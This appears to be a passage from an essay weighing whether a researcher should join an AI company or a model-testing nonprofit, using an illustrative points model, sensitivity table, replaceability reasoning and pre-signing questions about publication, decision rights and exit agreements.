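Suppose a researcher has two job offers for the next two years, one from an AI company and one from a nonprofit that tests models. She gives each job points for the good it would do. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

She thinks there is a 10% chance the company will use her work in an important decision, which would be worth 100 points, so she counts 10. She adds 15 for the value of her published results to outsiders and 10 for what she could do later with inside knowledge. She subtracts 12 for the reputation she would lend the company. The total is 23. The nonprofit job is worth 30, so she should refuse the company's offer.

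The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | First guess | Plausible range | Company job's total | Answer changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of use | 10% | 2% to 40% | 15 to 53 | 17% |
| Value to outsiders | 15 | 5 to 20 | 13 to 28 | 22 |
| Inside knowledge | 10 | 5 to 15 | 18 to 28 | 17 |
| Reputation lent | 12 | 6 to 20 | 29 to 15 | 5 |
| Next-best job | 30 | 10 to 40 | 23 | 23 |

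Within these ranges, only the chance of use and the value of the next-best job can reverse the answer. If the post is purely symbolic, the chance of use is zero and the total falls to 13. That is still better than a next-best job worth 10, which is roughly Shiller's position. Ellen's claim that the work is harmful in itself holds only if the harm to reputation is much larger, above 35 points given her other guesses.

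The sum changes if she counts only what she would add beyond a replacement. Suppose a replacement at either employer would achieve 60% of her research value but make no good use of inside knowledge. At the company she then adds 10 points from research and 10 from inside knowledge, and she subtracts nothing for the reputation boost because the company gets it whoever takes the job. Her total is 20, against 12 at the nonprofit, so she should accept. But if she thinks she is responsible for the reputation she lends, even though somebody else would have lent it, she subtracts 12 and gets 8, so she should refuse. People who accept the same forecasts can therefore reach different answers because they disagree about complicity.

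Leaving replaceability aside again, her 10% may combine two different possibilities. Perhaps there is an 80% chance that the post is symbolic, which would be worth 13 points, and a 20% chance that it is real. A real post would have a 50% chance of use and be worth 63 points in total. If she could find out before signing, she would take the company job only if it was real. Her expected total would then be 0.2 × 63 + 0.8 × 30 = 36.6, compared with 30 if she refused the job outright.

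She could also join, find out within six months whether the post is symbolic, and leave if it is. If the points build up evenly over time and the nonprofit would still hire her, she can expect about 33 points. This supports 80,000 Hours's advice to be ready to quit, but the gain disappears if she stays because of unvested shares or new friendships.

### Before signing

Both sides could settle much of this before she starts.

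| Subject | What the company could disclose | What the recruit could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Who decides on a release, and who can overrule them | Which decision did this team last change, and what did that cost the company? |
| Publication terms | Who reviews papers, on what grounds and how quickly | How many papers did reviewers block or delay last year? |
| Resources | The staff and computing power set aside for the team | How much of last year's allocation did the team receive? |
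| Exit terms | The full leaving agreement and the vesting schedule | Can the company take back vested shares or forbid criticism? |

A manager's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a job does good. 80,000 Hours points out that most employees will be honest about the good they think they do, but that they work there because they believe in the company. It suggests looking instead for commitments that require the company to give something up. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reduction jobs to try out for other roles, so it is worth getting the duties in writing, along with what happens if a manager wants to change them. Former team members can say whether the company kept earlier promises.

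Carlsmith negotiated his publication terms before he joined. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would regard losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. A less famous recruit may not get the same terms, but can ask what the standard ones are.

The recruit owes the company some honesty too. She doesn't have to announce that she may leave after a year, but she shouldn't promise confidentiality if she already intends to break it. Habryka similarly thought that job boards should not send people into companies as secret agents.

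Exit terms are the easiest part of the job for a recruit to check before she joins, and she will find them the hardest to change when she leaves. OpenAI gave some departing employees only seven days to sign their exit agreements. A recruit who asks for that agreement along with the offer can show it to a lawyer while she can still take another job.
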